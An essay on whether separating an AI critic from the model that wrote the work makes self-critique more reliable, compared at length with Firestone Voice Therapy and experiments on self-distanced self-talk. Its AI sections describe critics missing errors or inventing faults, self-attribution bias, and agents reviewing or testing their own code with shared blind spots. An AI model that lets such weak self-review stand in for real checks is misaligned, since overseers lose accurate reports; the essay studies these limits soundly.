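# Separating the critic from the generator: does it make self-critique more reliable?

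## What a critic does and what it means to separate one

In self-critique, a language model criticizes its own output, such as an answer to a question, an essay or a piece of code. Developers like the practice because the model is already available and they don't have to wait for a human reviewer, but its criticisms may not be reliable. The following example, slightly altered from UT Austin's course slides *Models should verify each other*, introduces the ways self-critique can fail.

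Suppose a language model is reviewing code it wrote for a web program that one company runs for many client businesses. The program keeps recent results in a cache so it can reuse them, and it stores each result under the user number of whoever requested it. Two businesses can each have a user 7. When the second user 7 logs in, the program retrieves the result it stored for the first, and one business sees the other's data. The program has no other bug.

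The generator is the model or person that produces the work, and the critic is whatever judges the work and states what is wrong with it. Here one model fills both roles. If it replies that the program is correct, that is a missed error, a fault the critic fails to report. If it complains that the program never deletes old results, when a line near the end does, that is a false alarm, a reported fault that doesn't exist. A single review can contain both mistakes, and one that wrongly complains about deletion while overlooking the problem with the user numbers may look thorough to someone who hasn't read the code.

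Researchers have no settled names for these mistakes, and they use the common term "false positive" with opposite meanings. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, use it for a wrong answer that the critic accepts, because the positive verdict in their experiments is "correct". Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, uses it for a fault that the critic invents, because there a positive means that the critic has found a fault.

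A critic can avoid missing errors by objecting to everything, or avoid false alarms by never objecting, so its rate of one mistake means little without its rate of the other. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), which describes an automatic code reviewer built at OpenAI, gives a formula for balancing the two. The value of showing a finding to a programmer is the chance that it is right times the harm it prevents, minus the effort of checking it, minus the chance that it is wrong times the harm of a false alarm. Suppose catching a real bug prevents 20 units of harm, checking takes 1 unit of effort, and a false alarm does 4 units of harm. A finding with a 50% chance of being right is then worth 10 − 1 − 2 = 7. One with a 10% chance is worth 2 − 1 − 3.6 = −2.6, so the reviewer should withhold such findings, even though one in ten is a real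 bug.

The wording of the request also shifts this balance. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warns users of its coding agent Claude Code that a reviewer told to find gaps will usually report some, even in sound work. (A coding agent is a language model that can read files, run commands and edit a program on its own.) This is practical advice from a vendor, not experimental evidence, but it explains why asking for harsher criticism is not an obvious cure for missed errors.

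### Degrees of separation

In the least separated arrangement, the model does the work and judges it in a single reply. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) uses one such prompt, which asks the model to write a patch (a set of changes to an existing program) and then rate the patch's correctness from 1 to 10. Because the model generates text in sequence, it writes the rating as a direct continuation of the patch.

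Criticism can also come in a later turn of the same conversation. A chat with a language model is a series of user and assistant turns, and the model takes all the earlier turns as input when it produces the next one. Other course slides from UT Austin give a typical request: "Review the change you just made. Did you miss anything?" In the cache example, the input would still include the original instructions, the discussion that followed and whatever reason the model gave for filing results by user number. The concern in the slides is that the easy continuation is to agree with all this. Asking for a second review in the same conversation does not remove the problem, since the input then includes the first review as well.

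A fresh context is a new session that holds the work but not the conversation that produced it. In Song's (2026) *Cross-Context Review*, a user and a model produce a piece of work in one session, the user copies only the finished text into a new session with a standard request for review, and the findings guide a revision. The model in the new session has no memory of the old one, whether a second or a year has passed, so Song rejects the comparison with a person who sleeps on a problem. Only the input changes, so a new session won't fix gaps left by the model's training, such as a failure to consider that two clients might have the same user number.

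How fresh a critic's context is depends on what it contains besides the work. Song's experiments include one review session that receives the original request along with the work, and another that receives only the work. A critic without the request can find contradictions in a program but may have no way to tell that it does the wrong job. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's reviewer sees the changes and the user's criteria, but not the reasoning behind the changes. *Reflect, Revise, Reuse* (2026) describes a similar design in *EvoSkill-GUI*, a system for agents that operate a computer through its screen. One model both acts and criticises, in separate sessions, and the critic receives the instruction and a record of what the agent did, but not the agent's reasoning or the right answer.

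When the critic is another model from the same family as the generator, its training also begins to differ. A family here is a group of related models of different sizes. Lu and colleagues give the example of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) checking answers from a Llama 3 model with 8 billion. They count a base model, which has learned only to continue text, as a different family from the assistants made by training it further. A "cross-family" critic in their results may therefore come from the same developer as the generator, and may even have been trained from the same base model.

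Using a model from another developer is a larger step, though outsiders can't easily tell how large. Song points out that a different developer guarantees neither different training data nor different mistakes. The new model may also simply be a better or worse reviewer, so a comparison between two critics can confuse independence with skill. Changing developers also doesn't automatically include the earlier steps. In one review set-up in UT Austin's slides, Claude gets the full transcript of a session with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and is asked whether it agrees with the diagnosis. The critic comes from a different developer but has still read the generator's full account.

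The remaining arrangement is a model trained only to criticise. Trębacz and colleagues name CriticGPT, which OpenAI presented in June 2024, as the forerunner of their own code reviewer. Their reviewer was trained specifically for the task, but it has the same underlying model as the generator. Degrees of separation therefore don't lie on a single scale, since such a critic is further from the generator in training than an ordinary model from a rival company, but closer in ancestry.

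### Attribution, judge and evidence

"Externalising the critic" can refer to three different changes, and a person can make any one of them to the review of the cache program without making the other two.

The change of attribution alters who appears to have written the work or the criticism. For example, a model might be asked to review a program it wrote after being told that a colleague wrote it. The same model is still the judge, and nobody has run the program. Khullar and colleagues build their experiments around this kind of change, and they distinguish explicit from implicit attribution. Explicit attribution is a statement such as "you wrote this". Implicit attribution comes from the layout of the conversation. A patch in an earlier assistant turn looks like the model's own work, while the same patch in a user's message does not. Because the experimenters can insert text into the assistant's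 turn, the apparent author can differ from the real one. They can present another model's patch as the critic's own, or show the critic its own patch in a new session as if someone else had written it.

Changing the judge means having a different critic examine the same work. Lu and colleagues come close to changing only the judge. Each of their critics receives the problem and the proposed answer, reasons about them and returns "correct" or "incorrect". A model gets the same two items whether it checks its own answer or another model's, so the main difference is which model does the judging. However, models differ in ability as well as in how closely they are related to the generator, which is Song's difficulty again.

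A fresh context is hard to classify because it changes two things at once. The work no longer appears in the assistant's turn, which changes who it is implicitly attributed to, and the judge no longer sees the old conversation, which changes the information it bases its judgement on. Song offers several reasons why a new session might help, including that the reviewer has no earlier decisions to hold on to, has much less text to read and sees no sign that it wrote the work. Comparing a fresh session with an old one cannot show which of these is responsible for any difference.

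An evidence check tests the criticism against something other than opinion, such as a program run, a source or a proof checker. For the cache program, a few lines of code can create a user 7 at each of two businesses, store a result for one, and check what the other receives. The model that wrote the program can run this test in the same conversation, without bringing in another judge or pretending that someone else wrote the program. Anthropic recommends checks of this kind to users of Claude Code, including test suites, a build that either succeeds or fails, and a screenshot to compare with a design. Having five more models vote on whether the bug exists would not add evidence of this kind.

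Evidence can refute a criticism as well as support it. In UT Austin's slides, a reviewer objects that no test covers two clients who share a user number. The generator points to a test that creates user 7 under both clients and fails when the old, faulty code is put back. Anyone can run that test to confirm that the objection was wrong. But a test checks only the cases it contains. A test with a single client would have passed with the bug still in place, and an agent that writes its own tests can miss the same case in both the code and the tests. Some criticisms cannot be tested this way. In the slides, a person decides what to do if the reviewer objects that the requested feature is itself unsafe.

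Evidence about one of these changes does not apply to the others. If a model judges its work more strictly when the work seems to come from someone else, that is no reason to expect a rival company's model to be a better critic. If a rival's model finds more bugs, the original model might still have found them by running the program. Practical systems often make all three changes together, so it is hard to attribute an improvement to any one of them.

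### Why the question matters now

Coding agents now review much of the code they write. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, in which 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code those agents wrote. A vendor of AI code review sponsored the survey, and 82% also said developers still read most or all such code by hand before it is merged. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a group at OpenAI that has Codex review its own changes, ask other agents for reviews and continue until those agents are satisfied; people may review the result but need not. At Anthropic, Claude writes about 90% of the code of Claude Code. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) describes a second agent that reads each change in a fresh context, and further agents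 that look for bugs and vote on the findings. Every reviewer in this process is Claude, as the developer's blog post *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) observes, so the critic has a separate context but is the same model as the generator.

Models also supply feedback for training other models. In constitutional self-critique, a model revises its answers against written principles. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) describes how researchers have replaced human ratings with a model's preferences and used checklist scores as a training reward. *AudioRSI* (2026) studies models that reason about sound. A copy of the model compares each of its attempts at a problem with the others, and the attempt's average result is weighted and added to the reward for a correct final answer. When two attempts reach the same answer, training favours the one whose reasoning the model prefers. Trębacz and colleagues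 accept more false alarms from a critic used in training than from one that reports to programmers, because in training they care most about catching mistakes.

The psychologist Robert Firestone developed Voice Therapy, which uses a similar technique with people. His daughter Lisa, also a psychologist, presents it in PsychAlive's *Bonus Episode*. According to The Glendon Association's *About Voice Therapy*, clients say their self-criticisms as if someone else were speaking to them, using "You're stupid" instead of "I think I'm stupid". This changes who the criticism is attributed to, but the client is still the one judging.

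## The Firestones' method and the clinical evidence for it

Voice Therapy grew out of group therapy sessions that Robert Firestone ran in the early 1970s, where he wondered why some feedback caused people so much pain. At first he accepted the old saying that the truth hurts, but he found that inaccurate criticism often hurt too, as he recalls in *Voice Therapy*, a book chapter on which he is first author. A false remark could set off a run of self-hating thoughts if it agreed with something bad the person already believed. The pain therefore reflected what people believed about themselves, whether or not it was true.

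In an early pilot study, participants said their self-criticisms aloud in a calm, reasonable tone, as "I" statements such as "I'm so stupid." Firestone then suggested rephrasing them as "you" statements. In the PsychAlive blog post *Voice Therapy*, he writes that he was shocked when even mild-mannered people attacked themselves with malice and intense anger. According to the chapter, which dates the more structured studies from 1977, some also took on postures, turns of phrase and regional accents like those of their parents.

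The anger suggests that the change of attribution matters, but the pilot study can't establish how much. Participants had already said the thoughts once when they repeated them as "you", and in therapy Firestone urges clients to speak louder and with more feeling. Repetition and encouragement may explain some of the anger. He describes no comparison group, whereas experiments on second-person and third-person self-talk use them. The Glendon Association says that most people already criticise themselves as "you" in their thoughts. This is hard to reconcile with participants beginning with "I", unless they were rephrasing their thoughts for a listener.

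### The five steps in Brad's case

Firestone calls a self-criticism spoken in this way a voice attack, and he calls the whole system of hostile thoughts behind it "the voice". He believes that people acquire it from their parents in childhood. The therapy has five steps, and the chapter follows a client, Brad, through them several times. Brad was a 47-year-old chief executive who worked such long hours that he had given up his friends. He was losing confidence, had become domineering at work, and had got into debt, as his father had.

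The first step is to put the attack into words. Brad said he had always seen himself as a loser, and Firestone asked him to say it as someone else would, starting with "You're a loser." Brad went on to call himself lazy, a failure and unable to do anything right. When he said he attributed his successes to luck, Firestone had him turn that into an attack as well: "You were just lucky this time." If every success is luck, none can count as evidence that Brad isn't a loser.

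In the second step, the client looks for the source of the attacks. When Firestone asked about this, Brad said they came from his father, who used to call him lazy and good for nothing. He added that his mother had considered his father a failure and had expected Brad to make up for it. He concluded that he had started to sabotage his business because he felt guilty about doing better than his father.

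In the third step, clients answer back, which they can do angrily, rationally or both. Brad told his absent father that he had been working since he was 14 and was not lazy, and that his father was the failure, not him. He was angrier with his mother, and told her that he had his own life and did not exist for her benefit.

In the fourth step, the client works out how the attacks affect his present behaviour. Brad decided that he worked compulsively to meet his mother's expectations and to make up for the inadequacy he felt under his father's criticism. In the fifth step, the client and therapist plan a change in behaviour. Brad began to take one day off a week to relax and see friends, which made him anxious and brought on new attacks to discuss in the next sessions.

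Clients usually go through the steps more than once, and the order is not strict. About a year into the therapy, Brad's father died, and Brad wanted to withdraw from people again. This time the attack was that he was "cold and heartless", a phrase both parents had used about him. He mentioned in a group session that he had always wanted to learn to drive a powerboat, but never found time to take up a friend's offer to teach him. Another member told him to ring the friend, fix a date and invite other people along. He did, and they responded well.

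### Testing an attack for truth

Finding the source of an attack doesn't settle whether it is true. Brad's father may have called him lazy out of bitterness, and Brad could still have been lazy. His record of work since he was 14 counts against the charge.

The Firestones do ask clients to test whether a self-attack is true, but accounts of the method differ on where this test belongs and whether to include it. In *Voice Therapy*, it comes at the end of the third step, when clients who have answered back "objectively evaluate any element of truth in the self-attack", without harshness, so that they can plan any needed changes. Robert Firestone's post for PsychAlive puts it in the fourth step and calls it reality testing. The Glendon Association's account and the five steps in Lisa Firestone's training slides, also titled *Voice Therapy*, leave it out. Both call only for a rational statement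 of how the client really is.

Wherever the test appears in the written steps, it comes after the reply. This order is awkward because someone who has just shouted that he is not a failure will find it hard to consider fairly whether he has failed at anything. A therapist who wanted an unbiased answer would ask for the evidence before the rebuttal. The chapter allows therapists to change the order, however, and one of its cases uses a different one.

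The published excerpts from Brad's sessions contain no separate test of whether his attacks on himself were true. Such a test would have had to separate what was true in each attack from what was false. "Lazy" was false on any reasonable reading. "Failure" was far too sweeping for a chief executive, but he had run up debts and was retreating from his position as leader, and in his reply to his father he simply denied the charge. Brad came closer to a test with "cold and heartless". He admitted that for years he had not been sociable or affectionate, but replied that he had deep feelings. He thus acknowledged something he could change and rejected the conclusion his parents had drawn from it.

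Amanda, the other client in the chapter, made a clearer concession. Her voice attacks included the claim that she needed a man to look after her. She rejected this view of marriage, but acknowledged that she sometimes acted like a child with her husband and that this was harming the relationship. In a later session she described this behaviour at length before Firestone asked her to answer back. She relied on her own memory of her behaviour, and her husband was not there to confirm or correct it.

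A case in Lisa Firestone's *Suicide and the Inner Voice*, a chapter in a 2006 American Psychological Association book, shows more plainly why the test is needed. A client called Fred had broken things during arguments with his wife and had once bitten her ear. In a hypothetical session that condenses what would probably take three or four, he attacks himself with the thoughts that he is dangerous, that people should keep away from him and that everyone would be better off if he were dead. The first thought was partly true, so if Fred had dismissed the whole attack as his father's opinion, he would have dismissed a sound warning along with a terrible conclusion that did not follow from it. The therapist tells him that the thoughts are not his own point of view, but also works with him on a plan to tell his wife he is annoyed before his anger builds up.

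The same chapter is inconsistent about how much realistic thinking the therapy involves. It quotes the book's editor, the psychologist Thomas Ellis, who wrote in 2001 that Voice Therapy "expressly discourages" therapists from replacing self-critical thoughts with more realistic ones and concentrates instead on where the thoughts came from. Yet Fred's therapist gives him homework in which he writes his attacks on one side of a page and a more realistic, more compassionate evaluation on the other.

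In all these cases the client does the evaluating, but the therapist is partly a second judge. The therapist can ask for examples, notice when an honest admission is turning into another attack, and remind Brad of facts he mentioned a month earlier. But the therapist has seldom seen the client at work or at home, so most of the therapist's information comes from the client, who is the generator in language-model terms.

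The fifth step comes closest to an evidence check. When Brad invited people out on the boat, he acted on the assumption that he fitted in and that people liked him. His friends could have made excuses, so their response gave him evidence that his own opinion could not. The evidence was weak, because friends may accept an invitation out of politeness.

Brad soon had another attack: "You can fool everybody else, but you can't fool me!" Like the remark about luck, this can't be disproved by evidence, because any friendliness is taken as proof that he has deceived people. The Firestones call such attacks rebuttals and warn clients to expect them whenever they make progress. The warning may well stop people from giving up, but it also makes the theory hard to refute, because the Firestones can take both a fall and a rise in voice attacks as signs that the therapy is working.

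### The self-help version

Lisa Firestone has adapted the method for people to use alone. PsychAlive's *How to Tame Your Inner Critic* has them write down their self-criticisms as "I" statements, then rewrite each one beside the original as a "you" statement. They then think about who the words sound like and answer each criticism with a realistic, compassionate "I" statement. While writing these replies, they should be "diligent in shutting out any rebuttals" from the inner critic. In the remaining steps, they notice how the attacks affect their behaviour and act differently.

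The exercise calls for a realistic reply but includes no way to check whether the criticism is right. PsychAlive's *4 Steps to Conquer Your Inner Critic* describes the critical voice as "not a reflection of reality" in its first step, two steps before the reader writes a reply. It suggests answering "You're such an idiot" by writing that you may struggle at times but are smart and competent in many ways. Almost anyone could write this truthfully, including someone who has just made a foolish and expensive mistake.

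Suppose an accountant's self-criticism is "You got last month's figures wrong." She can check the figures. If they are right, she has a better answer than any statement about her general competence, and if they are wrong, she needs to correct them. A compassionate reply would not correct any errors in them. Someone doing the self-help exercise therefore decides against the criticism in advance instead of testing it.

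That decision may still be good advice. "You're a failure" is too vague to check, and a person who is used to attacking herself may lose the argument even if the charge is weak. Shutting out rebuttals at least stops the argument before the attacks resume. In the full therapy, the client and therapist deal with the rebuttals together, but someone writing alone has no therapist to help if the writing turns into a longer list of faults. A person who shuts out rebuttals, however, may reject true criticisms along with the false ones.

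However, the Firestones consider some self-praise inaccurate and regard it as part of the voice. Brad traced his vanity to his mother, who told him he could be president of the United States. Lisa Firestone's slides include a vanity questionnaire with items such as "You're the real brains behind this operation." The slides also give a model reply from "the real me", who catches on fast and does a good job at work. The first statement is meant to be a distortion and the second realistic, but nobody could tell which was accurate without looking at the person's work.

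### What the clinical evidence supports

Most of the support for the method comes from the people who developed it. In one case history, Brad reported at follow-up that some of his worst thoughts had gone and that he no longer saw himself as a loser, and he had formed a close relationship with a woman. In another, Amanda became calmer as a mother and happier in her marriage over two years. But these two cases are presented to illustrate the steps, so they don't show how many other clients improved, or how Brad and Amanda would have fared with a different treatment.

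They also can't isolate the effect of saying "you", because Brad expressed a lot of anger, came to a new understanding of his childhood, attended a group, took a day off each week and started seeing his friends again. He said his life would not have changed unless he had changed his behaviour, so the boat trip may have mattered more than saying "you".

A controlled trial would compare clients who received Voice Therapy with similar clients who received another treatment or none. Researchers could test the effect of speaking in the second person by giving two groups the same therapy and having only one of them say "you". In *Suicide and the Inner Voice*, Lisa Firestone called outcome research essential. She wrote that studies of clients in ordinary practice were planned and that randomised trials would also be needed. No controlled trial of Voice Therapy appears to have been published since.

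The therapist directory GoodTherapy calls the Firestones' voice therapy "evidence-based", but the studies it lists are about other treatments. Several concern compassion-focused therapy or chair work, in which a client speaks as the critic from one chair and answers from another. Three are about a different kind of voice therapy, which treats hoarseness and other disorders of the speaking voice.

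The chapter *Voice Therapy* points out, more reasonably, that the Firestones' method has much in common with cognitive therapy, which many trials support. Both methods bring automatic negative thoughts into the open. However, the evidence for cognitive therapy applies mainly to the parts the two share. Lisa Firestone lists the search for origins and the emphasis on emotion among the main differences, and both are prominent in Brad's sessions.

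The Firestones' quantitative research concerns a questionnaire called the Firestone Assessment of Self-Destructive Thoughts (FAST). Each of its 84 items is a voice attack written in the second person, and people rate how often they experience it. The items come from what clients said in therapy and fall into 11 levels, from everyday self-criticism to thoughts that urge suicide. The questionnaire is meant to help clinicians judge the risk that someone will harm themselves.

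Lisa Firestone (1993), in *Application of a Theoretical Model to the Development of a New Instrument*, tested an earlier, 110-item version of the questionnaire. She gave it, along with nine other questionnaires, to 507 people in psychotherapy, 93 of whom had attempted suicide. Its scores correlated with past attempts at 0.31, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.18 for the Beck Hopelessness Scale, an established measure, and 0.26 for the Suicide Probability Scale, which was not significantly lower than 0.31. Adding the new questionnaire to these two measures and to facts such as age and income improved the identification of past attempters.

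At the cut-off she chose, the questionnaire correctly identified 61% of the people who had attempted suicide and 71% of those who had not. In her sample, it flagged about 57 people who had attempted suicide and missed 36, but it also flagged about 120 with no known attempt, so roughly two in three flags were false alarms. A clinician might accept that rate, since overlooking a person at risk is much worse than asking an unnecessary question, but a high score alone is weak evidence about any one client.

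Later studies used the shorter FAST. Firestone and Firestone (1998), in *Voices in suicide*, reported results from 1,358 people, including inpatients, outpatients and people outside treatment. Scores again distinguished those who had attempted suicide from those who had not. Lisa Firestone's 2006 chapter reports that people's total scores were stable, with a correlation of 0.94 between two occasions. It also reports that the test correctly classified 95.8% of people who were thinking about suicide and 89.2% of those who were not. This accuracy is less surprising because some of the items are themselves thoughts about suicide.

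All these results concern the questionnaire as a measure of risk. They relate scores to past attempts or present thoughts, not to later behavior. They don't show whether clients get better when they phrase their self-criticisms as "you" statements, or whether the criticisms are true. If a person endorsed "You're a failure at everything you try", the answer would still help a clinician assess risk even if the statement were false.

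It is also unclear whether the questionnaire measures anything as distinct as "the voice". In the 1993 study, scores correlated at 0.83 with a standard depression scale and at 0.74 with a measure of shame. Very depressed people tend to think badly of themselves, so much of what the questionnaire measures may be depression. Lisa Firestone found it interesting how easily participants recognised themselves in the "you" statements, and some reacted physically to them. But she didn't give anyone the same items as "I" statements, so the effect of the second-person wording is untested here too.

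### The voice as an internalised parent

In *The "inner voice" and suicide* (1986), Robert Firestone described the voice as a defence that began in family interactions, and his *Basic Tenets of Separation Theory* (2024) still traces it to painful exchanges between parent and child. According to Lisa Firestone, the most destructive thoughts originate when a parent loses control and the frightened child identifies with the powerful, angry adult instead of its own helpless self. The child takes in the parent's hostility in that moment and later directs it at itself, so the voice represents the parent at his or her worst.

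The main evidence is what clients say after speaking an attack aloud. They remark that their father used to say the same thing, or that they got the feeling from their mother. Lisa Firestone reports that almost everyone she has treated with the method connects the voice with someone from their past. In his post for PsychAlive, Robert Firestone argues that these insights are "relatively free of therapist theoretical bias" because clients need little interpretation from the therapist to reach them.

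The transcripts give reason to doubt this. *Voice Therapy* says that in the first step therapists suggest that clients speak as a parent would speak to them. After Brad named his father, Firestone asked him to express how his father had felt about him, and then asked what attacks would be coming from his mother. He also offered his own interpretation, that Brad's father had projected his shortcomings onto his son. A client who hears his parents in the voice after such requests has not discovered the connection independently, because the therapist had already suggested it. Robert Firestone himself observes that members of group therapy also get cues from one another about how to express their attacks.

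The theory also allows many kinds of match between an attack and a parent. An attack may repeat a parent's actual words, express an attitude the parent showed in other ways, or reflect the general atmosphere at home. Brad remembered his father's insults word for word, which is a fairly specific match, but for other attacks he pointed to how his parents had looked at him. With so many possibilities, most people could match most criticisms to a parent, whether or not the criticism came from that parent.

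Lisa Firestone also cites the FAST as evidence that the voices are parental attitudes the clients have taken in. She reasons that participants in the early clinical studies identified their voices as parental statements or attitudes, and that the questionnaire built from those statements detects suicide risk better than other measures do. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the questionnaire would work equally well if the thoughts had come from schoolmates, depression or no particular source. She took the suicidal items from people who had attempted suicide, so one would expect other people who had done so to recognise them.

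Better evidence would have to come from someone other than the client. Researchers could ask brothers and sisters separately what the parents used to say, or play recordings of voice attacks to relatives who did not know which client was speaking and see whether they could pick out the right family. Even this would be difficult if the voice preserves a parent's worst moments, because nobody else may have been in the room. A sister who remembers a patient father could be right about how he usually behaved and still not have seen those moments.

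## Experiments on people judging their own thoughts and arguments

### Talking to oneself as "you"

Research on Voice Therapy hasn't compared people who address themselves as "you" with people who say "I", but Dolcos and Albarracin (2014) did so in *The inner speech of behavioral regulation*. They had psychology students write advice to themselves, beginning every sentence with one pronoun or the other. In the second of their three experiments, 143 students either wrote such advice to prepare for a set of anagrams or went straight to the anagrams. Those who wrote "you" solved 17.6 on average, compared with 15.6 for those who wrote "I" and 15.5 for those who wrote no advice.

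In the first experiment, students imagined themselves as a story character facing a choice, so their advice had nothing to do with anagrams. The "you" group still solved about one and a half more anagrams than the "I" group. In the third, students who advised themselves about exercise as "you" intended to exercise for 12.6 hours over the next two weeks, compared with 10.3 for the "I" group, though nobody checked how much either group did. Both differences were only just statistically significant. If the pronoun had no effect, chance alone would produce differences that large nearly one time in twenty.

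Dolcos and Albarracin's explanation resembles the Firestones'. Children hear "you" from parents and teachers, and later use it on themselves. But Dolcos and Albarracin mean guidance and encouragement, such as "You can do it", while the Firestones mean a parent's hostility. The experiments can't show which explanation is right, because the students wrote themselves advice rather than attacks, and there is no reason to expect that attacks such as "You're a failure" would help people solve anagrams.

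*Self-talk as a regulatory mechanism* (2014) reports seven studies, with 585 people in total, that compared using "I" in self-talk with using other pronouns and one's own name. In two of the studies, people had to make a good first impression or speak in public. Those who avoided "I" felt less distress, and observers rated their performance higher. They also spent less time afterward going over the speech in unhelpful ways. Socially anxious people benefited about as much as others.

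The observers' ratings are better evidence than a speaker's own report of feeling calm, because someone who stops brooding over a bad speech will feel better even though the speech was bad. However, the ratings measure how well people spoke, not how they judged their own speeches.

Later experiments mostly support the effect on emotion. *Third-person self-talk facilitates emotion regulation without engaging cognitive control* (Moser, Dougherty and colleagues, 2017) recorded brain activity while people thought about unpleasant pictures and memories using either "I" or their own name (distanced self-talk). *An event-related potential investigation of distanced self-talk* repeated the picture task with 67 people, and distanced self-talk again reduced a brain response that accompanies emotional arousal. *Does Distanced Self-Talk Facilitate Emotion Regulation* reported two larger experiments in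 which distanced self-talk weakened emotional reactions to bad memories of varying intensity.

The effect doesn't extend to every kind of distress. In *Pain From a Distance*, Gunnarsson and Agerström (2024) used cold to cause pain in 292 people and gave some of them cue cards for third-person self-talk. They found few significant differences between this group and those who used "I" or neither kind of self-talk.

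*The effectiveness of self-distanced versus self-immersed reflections among adults* (Murdoch, Chapman and colleagues, 2022) combined 25 experiments in which 2,397 people reflected on a stressful event from their past. Distanced reflection had an advantage of 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.33). This means a random person from the distanced group would do better than a random person from the immersed group about 55% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. Murdoch and colleagues had doubts about the quality of the experiments and concluded that the benefit remains uncertain.

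A few researchers have studied decisions instead of feelings. *Distanced self-talk increases rational self-interest* used the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide a sum of money and the other has no say. The individual studies were too small to detect the effect reliably. Even a reliable effect would be little evidence about accuracy, because the game has no correct answer, and a player who keeps more money hasn't judged anything more accurately than a generous one.

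### Speaking as the critic

In emotion-focused therapy's two-chair work, the therapist, much like Robert Firestone, encourages the client to express the inner critic's anger or contempt. The client does this from one chair, then answers from the other. Bailey, Halamová and Gablíková (2022), in *Qualitative Analysis of Chair Tasks in Emotion-Focused Therapy Video Sessions*, studied 12 filmed sessions, some with an inner critic in the other chair and some with an imagined relative or other important person. They sorted 109 self-critical statements by content. Nearly half were about behaviour, meaning what the client had done wrong or what she ought to do instead.

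Criticisms of behaviour are among the easiest to check, since a woman who accuses herself of neglecting a friend can ask the friend. But the therapy leads the client to protect herself from the critic instead of checking what she accuses herself of. The most common statements in the sessions, 170 in all, were self-protective. Typically, the client tells the critic what she needs, such as for it to stop putting her down. That may be the right response to a bully, real or imagined, but it doesn't address whether she neglected her friend.

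Bailey and colleagues cite work by Shahar and colleagues as promising evidence that two-chair dialogue reduces self-criticism and increases self-compassion. Reducing self-criticism is a sensible goal for people who attack themselves constantly. But a fall in self-criticism, like a fall in the number of complaints from a code reviewer, is a weak measure of accuracy, because it would be just as large if the client had dropped her true criticisms along with the false ones.

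*Intrapersonal emotion regulation training in virtual reality* (Zisquit, Klomek and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary empty-chair work with a virtual-reality version in which people talk to themselves while switching between two avatars. Both groups reported lasting reductions in depression, anxiety and stress, and the avatar version may have worked better. Because the control group did chair work, the comparison can't show how much people would have improved with neither.

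Voice Dialogue also uses chairs, but its facilitator interviews the critic with curiosity, asking where it came from and what it is trying to do, rather than challenging it or encouraging the client to fight back. In Indramohan, Brown and colleagues' (2025) *'From a place of vulnerability'*, nine students and staff at a university who considered their self-esteem low each had one session of 60 to 90 minutes. A researcher interviewed them at least a week later.

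All nine participants found it useful to change places in the room. One, called Tom in the study, said the physical distance gave him emotional distance, so he could talk about himself "from a third person's perspective". Another, Fatima, had been crying in one chair and felt removed from the emotion when she moved to the other. Eight of the nine described a changed relationship with the critic.

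These accounts closely match what the Firestones say their clients experience, but they are weak evidence that the session caused a lasting change. The study had no comparison group, and participants filled in the scales of self-criticism and self-esteem only before the session. Two of the study's authors also ran the sessions. Participants might have made some of the same remarks after an hour of a therapist's friendly attention, without a second chair. Nine interviews are not enough to support Indramohan and colleagues' conclusion that the method has "therapeutic utility" on its own.

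A person also can't tell whether a critic is right just by gaining distance from the critic. Tom could describe his faults from a third-person perspective and still get them wrong, as people often do when they describe someone else.

Werner-Riccetti, Tibubos and colleagues (2025), in *The inner critical voice among university students and patients with depression*, come closest to testing the first step of Voice Therapy. They put 184 students and 45 hospital patients with depression into a bad mood, then had them speak aloud as their inner critics, addressing themselves as "you". Word counts showed that patients used more pronouns and more negative emotion words than students, especially words for sadness, whereas Firestone was struck by his clients' anger. But everyone used "you", so the study can't show whether saying "I" would have produced milder attacks. Word counts also can't show whether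 a harsh criticism is true.

### Disputing a thought and testing it

Cognitive therapists ask clients to examine self-critical thoughts in two main ways. On a thought record, the client writes down the evidence for and against a thought, then a more balanced version of it. In a behavioural experiment, the client predicts what will happen if the thought is true, then tests the prediction. The behavioural experiment is an evidence check, but the thought record depends on what the client remembers and thinks to write down, so the client is still judging the criticism from the same memories that produced it.

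Suppose a lecturer thinks, "My students can't follow me." On a thought record, she might note that two students looked bored and another thanked her after class. For a behavioural experiment, she could predict that most of the class will fail a five-minute quiz, then give the quiz. If most pass, she has a good reason to drop the thought, but if most fail, she should believe it more strongly and change her lectures.

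A therapy trial could easily count that second outcome as a failure, because researchers often measure such techniques by how much people still believe a thought afterwards and how much it upsets them. Experiments on cognitive defusion, which teaches people to see a thought as only a thought, are one example. But believing a self-criticism less makes someone's judgment more accurate only if the criticism was false. To measure accuracy, a trial would need to include both true and false self-criticisms, and test whether belief rose in the true ones and fell in the false ones.

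Seeking relief from self-criticism may even conflict with judging it accurately. Indramohan and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can keep their self-criticism going by reasoning with the inner critic, weighing pros and cons, or trying to refute it. If so, the rational reply in Voice Therapy could prolong the argument it is meant to end. But people also weigh pros and cons to find out whether a criticism is fair. A quiz has an advantage here because its result lets the lecturer stop arguing.

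### Judging one's own argument as someone else's

To measure accuracy, researchers need a task with known right answers, such as a logic problem. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015) used such problems in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* to find out how people judge their own arguments when they think someone else wrote them.

In the second of the two experiments, 174 people recruited online gave quick answers to five short problems. They then wrote an argument for each answer and could change the answer. Finally, they saw each problem again with a reminder of their own answer, plus another participant's answer and argument, and had another chance to change their answer.

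For one problem, the researchers secretly presented each participant's own argument, written a few minutes earlier, as another participant's. The reminder of the participant's own answer showed one they hadn't given. It showed the valid answer if they had answered wrongly, and the most common wrong answer if they had answered correctly.

Afterwards, 46% said they had noticed a switch. The researchers excluded them from the main analysis, along with eight people who had chosen a third answer. Of the remaining 86 people, 58% rejected their own argument. The figure was 56% in the first experiment, which had 237 participants and no quick-answer stage.

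People were also better at telling good arguments from bad. In the second experiment, they rejected 69% of their arguments for wrong answers and 43% of those for right ones. They had shown no such ability when writing the arguments, when they changed 20% of their wrong answers and 24% of their right ones. Missed errors (wrong answers kept) therefore fell from 80% to 31%, while false alarms (right answers abandoned) rose from 24% to 43%.

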